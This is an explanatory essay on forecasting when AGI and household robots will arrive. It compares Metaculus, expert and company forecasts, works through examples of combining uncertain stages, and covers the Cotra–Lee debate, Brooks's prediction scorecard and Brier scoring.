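Summaries can mislead even when the survey question is clear. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that the institute's blog post on a later wave made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI overtaking them at forecasting, and that the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

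### Dates from Metaculus, banks and a survey on chores

Metaculus updates its forecasts continuously, so they reflect news sooner than an annual survey does. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026, based on nearly 2,000 forecasts, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away. But in the year before February 2026, both dates moved two years later.

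The Metaculus definition of AGI includes general robotic skills, but it doesn't require an AI to manage long projects or produce original scientific ideas. So an AI might do most office jobs and still not meet the definition because robotics had lagged, or it might meet the definition without being able to do those jobs. The Metaculus median of 2033 is 17 years earlier than the expert panel's 2050, but the two dates are for different events.

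Forecasts can depend as much on who makes them as on how AGI is defined. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the Metaculus definition gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048. In 2023, the superforecasting team Samotsvety used the same definition and gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which probably explains part of the gap. Samotsvety's members had also spent much more time on AI. Their earlier date may not come from knowing more, though, because people who expect AI to matter soon are more likely to study it.

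Published dates for household robots cover an even wider range of events:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla sells its Optimus humanoid to the public | End of 2027 |
| Metaculus users | Someone develops a reliable general household robot | Median in mid-2032 |
| Adam Jonas, Morgan Stanley | A general-purpose humanoid does household chores | About 2035 |
| Bank of America's report, as Fortune describes it | Humanoids reach households | 2040s |

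These dates conflict less than they seem to, because a company can sell a robot years before it is reliable, and a reliable robot may take many more years to become common. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk expects the Optimus rollout to be "agonizingly slow." The Bank of America report cites a projection that warehouses, car plants and other factories will account for 72% of humanoid installations by 2027.

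The wording also helps to explain why Metaculus users were so confident about a cheap robot that learns from video. The reasons that Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* lists for a high probability include unclear criteria and the fact that many robots already cost less than $20,000. The users' 74% forecast may therefore partly reflect the chance that a limited robot qualifies under a generous reading of the criteria.

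In 2020 and 2021, researchers asked 65 experts in Britain and Japan about individual chores instead of complete robots. They estimated what share of the time people spend on each chore could be automated within five and ten years. For washing dishes, their estimate was 47% within ten years, or by about 2031. This could mean that a robot handles every step in about half of homes, or that it loads the dishwasher in every home but leaves the pans to a person. The dishwasher-loading robot would be much easier to build, and neither robot would necessarily meet the Metaculus definition of a general household robot.

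### Whose judgment to trust

AI researchers know how the systems work and which problems have stayed hard despite effort. A large sample can also cancel out individual mistakes, as long as people don't all make the same one. But Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that experts in many fields predict poorly. In 2022 the respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Their later dates for whole occupations deserve less weight because the answers change so much with the wording of the question.

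People who run AI companies see new models months before anyone else. 80,000 Hours judged in 2025 that these leaders had been the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic. Their forecasts may be biased toward early dates because they need to raise money, and because few people would start such a company if they expected success to take 50 years. Their reports of what a model can already do deserve more weight than their predicted arrival dates.

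The same applies to people who build robots, but their forecasts are harder to check. A software company can release its model for anyone to test, while a robot company can choose to show only the runs that went well. Its engineers know how often the robot fails and what it costs to repair, so their private data is unusually valuable. Levine and Brooks both run robot companies, yet their forecasts differ by years, so commercial interests don't all push forecasts in one direction. A survey of roboticists from many companies and universities would be more informative than any one roboticist's forecast, especially if it asked how often robots fail in unfamiliar homes.

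Unlike the other groups, superforecasters have a measured record of good predictions. But that record comes mostly from political and economic questions that resolved within a year or so, and their skill may not carry over to a new technology decades away. The 2022 group had already been wrong about how quickly training computation would grow. On METR's eight-hour horizon, the panel's superforecasters were more accurate than its experts, though both groups expected slower progress than occurred.

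The institute plans to run its panel through 2028 and should by then have many more short-range forecasts to score. It could then give more weight to the people who were right about time horizons or robots. Their AGI dates would still need to be tested separately, because someone can predict next year's benchmark results by extending a trend without knowing how far it must continue to reach AGI.

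## Combining the estimates into a dated forecast

Most surveys ask about one event at a time, but forecasting when robots will do much of the world's physical work requires at least two estimates: when a capable robot will exist, and how long mass production will take after that. Adding the two medians can give the wrong median for the total, and it doesn't show how likely an unusually early or late date is.

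### Adding two uncertain stages

In this made-up example, capable robots arrive in 3, 8 or 20 years, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Mass production then takes another 4, 8 or 15 years, with the same probabilities. If the stages are independent, meaning that knowing the length of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other, we can multiply their probabilities.

| | Production takes 4 years | Production takes 8 years | Production takes 15 years |
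|---|---|---|---|
| Robots arrive in 3 years | 7 years in total (9%) | 11 years (12%) | 18 years (9%) |
| Robots arrive in 8 years | 12 years (12%) | 16 years (16%) | 23 years (12%) |
| Robots arrive in 20 years | 24 years (9%) | 28 years (12%) | 35 years (9%) |

The median is the shortest total time by which the cumulative chance of finishing passes 50%. That chance is 9% at 7 years, 21% at 11, 33% at 12, 49% at 16 and 58% at 18. The median is therefore 18 years, although the medians of the two stages add up to 16. Only one combination takes ten years or less, so the chance of finishing within ten years is 9%.

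Now suppose the stages are always fast or slow together. The total is then 7 years (30%), 16 years (40%) or 35 years (30%). The median falls to 16 years, the chance of finishing within ten years rises to 30%, and the chance of waiting more than 30 years rises from 9% to 30%. The average wait is 19 years whether or not the stages are linked.

Both versions assume that the robots will certainly arrive. If there is a 15% chance that they never do, every probability in the table shrinks by 15%, and the median for independent stages moves from 18 years to 23.

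### What could link the stages

The most obvious link between the two stages is AI that speeds up engineering. If AI becomes good enough to run a household robot within three years, similar systems could probably help design factories and find substitutes for scarce parts. If AI progress stalls, both stages could be slow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra agreed that many disagreements about AI come down to how much AGI would speed up science, infrastructure and manufacturing. A forecaster who expects a large effect should treat the timing of the two stages as strongly correlated.

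A shorter first stage could also mean a longer second one. If robots arrived in three years, few factories would be ready to make them, but if they took 20 years, a large industry might already be making simpler machines. If this relationship always held, the total would be 16, 18 or 24 years, with no chance of finishing within ten.

Stages can also overlap, so adding their lengths can give too late a date. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four years to go from the human range to superhuman intelligence. The forecast time for human-range AI to spread is longer, so superhuman AI usually arrives before the spread is complete. Robot makers could similarly build factories before their robots fully work, if investors are willing to pay.

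### Multiplying many steps

Another method is to list everything that must happen by a deadline and multiply the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) did this for AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Its estimates for the steps ranged from 16% to 95%, and their product was 0.4%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. But small errors in the individual probabilities compound quickly. Ten steps at 58% each give a combined probability of about 0.4%, while ten at 75% give nearly 6%.

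It is also hard to imagine what the world would be like after the earlier steps have happened. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave each a 50% chance, or 1.6% overall. After Trump had passed four of them, the same estimates implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%. His early successes were evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and so more likely to pass the later stages too. Similarly, if the world has AGI software by 2035, robotics will probably have advanced faster than we would otherwise expect.

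A forecaster should also check that every step is necessary. A chain that requires humanoid robots, for example, leaves out any other way to automate the same work.

### Why Cotra says ten years and Lee says fifty

Cotra and Lee's dispute over self-sufficient AI shows how much these choices matter. Cotra thinks it might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years.

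Their estimates for the second stage are far apart. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. Lee's estimate is 10 to 20 years, so even if a working humanoid appeared tomorrow, mass production would take at least Cotra's full ten years. But Cotra starts counting later than Lee, when AI has the last of the abilities it needs. She expects earlier systems to have automated much of the work by then, so her stages overlap.

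Cotra and Lee are closest in their views on robot control. Cotra mentions that Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Cotra expects physical skills to develop as office skills did. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but training on very broad data later produced coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Lee is less sure that anyone can predict when a robot will be reliable enough, because Waymo's last few errors took so long to fix.

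Their disagreement about bodies goes beyond whether today's hands are good enough. Lee points out that for most factory tasks, a simpler robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work if a person brings it the parts. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs this way and hire people for the rest. The remaining work, which a self-sufficient AI population would also have to do, would be scattered around the world, such as at a particular mine in Chile or up a telephone pole. Cotra asked whether an AI population that needed millions of bodies could get by with only thousands of humans among them, and Lee said no.

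Lee also thinks repair could hold robots back even after production takes off. Cotra didn't answer this point directly. It may be the easiest of their disagreements to settle, because companies that use humanoids in factories can record how often the robots break down and what each repair costs.

Unwritten know-how is harder to measure. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the missing workers knew things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could use textbooks and experiments to work out whatever was missing.

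They also differ over how profitable that automation would be. Lee asks whether a chip factory would run much faster without its workers. Cotra expects most of the gain to come from building more factories, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she foresees. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that the main obstacle may be expertise that is hard to write down. If so, AI companies would have a strong reason to collect that expertise but would find it difficult to turn into training data.

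Cotra also describes a second route to self-sufficient AI, in which highly intelligent AI develops tiny machines that copy themselves. Only one route has to succeed, so their probabilities combine differently from those of two stages that must both succeed. Suppose, for example, that robots have a 40% chance of making AI self-sufficient within ten years, and new inventions have an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.6 × 0.8), or 52%. Someone could therefore think that robots will probably take longer than ten years and still agree with Cotra's overall forecast.

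### What would change their minds

Their interviewer, Clara Collier, asked what they would look for over the next two or three years.

| Who | Observation | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | General-purpose robots stop getting better at handling changes around them | A later date for the robot route |
| Cotra | Machines take over more of the work of making chips, power and robots | Her forecast is on track; if they don't, progress is slower than she expects |
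| Cotra | An explanation of why robot hands are poor, such as whether $100 million could buy a great one | A clearer idea of whether the obstacle is knowledge or profit |
| Lee | Humanoids become more numerous, capable, cheap and repairable faster than he expects | An earlier date |
| Lee | The number of humanoids takes off, even if they aren't very good | A sign that he is wrong |
| Lee | Robotics advances quickly, but companies make few humanoids | People will remain essential |

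The evidence from 2026 favors Cotra slightly. Robots improved at working in unfamiliar homes, and humanoid production kept growing fast. But most buyers still want humanoids for research or publicity, so the production figures don't yet show that the robots are cheap to run or easy to repair.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Forecasters' records can help us decide how much weight to give their estimates. On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He dated each one "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall.

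| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Hit: language models in 2023, though he didn't foresee what it would be |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Hit: under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Hit, called early: no robot is close |
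| People can buy a conversational agent with long-term context | 2025 | Miss: Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| Tourists fly to the edge of space more than once a week | By 2026 | Miss: one company paused flights and the other was building new craft |
| A driverless taxi takes people anywhere within part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Disputed |

By the start of 2025, Waymo's taxi service in San Francisco seemed to match the last prediction, eight years earlier than Brooks had expected. He doesn't consider his forecast clearly wrong, because people still help the cars. Remote staff advise them when they are stuck, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for help at dark traffic lights that replies were delayed and stationary cars blocked intersections.

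Brooks is right that the cars aren't fully autonomous, but a passenger could reasonably say that his prediction failed. A forecast about household robots could cause the same disagreement unless the forecaster states how much remote help is allowed.

In mid-2026, Brooks graded seven more predictions before their dates and retired the long tables (Brooks 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). Few dates were left, and many of the technologies had not developed as people had imagined. He will still publish annual reviews and mention each of the 19 open predictions when its date comes up.

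The risk of grading early seems small here. One of the seven predictions was that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 large US cities before 2028. Waymo planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in a year. Brooks also relaxed his definition to include taxis with remote help, which made his prediction less likely to come true.

Brooks's record is good evidence against believing companies' early dates, but weaker evidence about when the events will happen. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. Brooks gets full credit for saying that robots wouldn't care for the elderly before 2028, even though he now thinks they are much further away. His "by" dates are a better test of timing, and some of those were too early.

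Brooks's scorecard also lists 20 predictions that executives made about self-driving cars. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those came true. He chose the predictions, so they aren't a random sample, but they are a useful warning against relying on a company's announced dates.

Brooks's newer predictions may be harder to grade. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks (2025) expects the dexterity of humanoids in use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has since written that it could improve markedly and still be pathetic. Without a list of tasks, people could look at the same robot in 2036 and disagree about whether he was right.

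### Older predictions and a misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range. About a third of the predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life, so they found little support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

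Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Brooks and Moravec were among those who appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

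Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The preference for dates about 20 years away therefore remained, but was weaker. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that predictions are biased towards early dates because optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

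The failures don't show that a forecast of 20 years is wrong today, because forecasters in 1970 couldn't watch AI write programs or robots fold laundry. But Armstrong and Sotala also give a reason for caution that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts predict best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who forecast AGI almost never do.

They also distinguish between progress that needs only work and money, which people predict fairly well, and progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians rarely tried to put a date on. Mass-producing a finished robot is mostly the first kind of progress, while giving it a reliable sense of touch may be the second. A robot forecast should therefore usually give a wider range of dates for the first stage, developing the robot, than for mass-producing it.

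### Right about robots, wrong about money

The annual State of AI Report (2026) makes predictions for the following year and later grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Many of the misses were right about the direction but wrong about the date. For example, the 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model came true, but not within a year.

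In 2024 State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. Instead, investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, and Figure's valuation went from $2.6 billion to $39 billion in 19 months. *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that the forecast had merged the question of whether humanoids would work commercially with the question of whether investors would keep funding the attempt. The doubts about finding a product that customers want may still turn out to be right.

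For a forecast in stages, this means money can arrive long before a capable robot does. It could pay for factories early and shorten the second stage, but it could also run out if the robots take too long, leaving fewer companies to build them.

### Scoring a probability

The State of AI predictions had no probabilities, so a hit rate of 48% is hard to judge. It would be about right for someone who gave each prediction a 50% chance, but too low for someone who gave each one a 90% chance.

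A Brier score solves this problem. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the usual modern version is:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score.

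In the earlier made-up robot forecast, one person treats the stages as independent and gives a 9% chance of finishing within ten years. Another treats them as linked and gives 30%. If mass production happens by then, the first person scores (0.09 − 1)² = 0.83 and the second scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.09.

People get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance is 30%, an answer of 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. An answer of 0% would have a 70% chance of scoring 0 and a 30% chance of scoring 1, for an expected score of 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better.

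A score also needs a baseline. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on his original scale. Someone who had said 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.42, so the forecaster had some skill at telling wet days from dry ones.

One result can't show whether 9% or 30% was the better forecast, because both allow for either outcome. Waiting ten years for each new result wouldn't help much either. Forecasters can learn more by also giving probabilities on questions that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether a robot will average 100 household chores between human interventions by the end of 2028.
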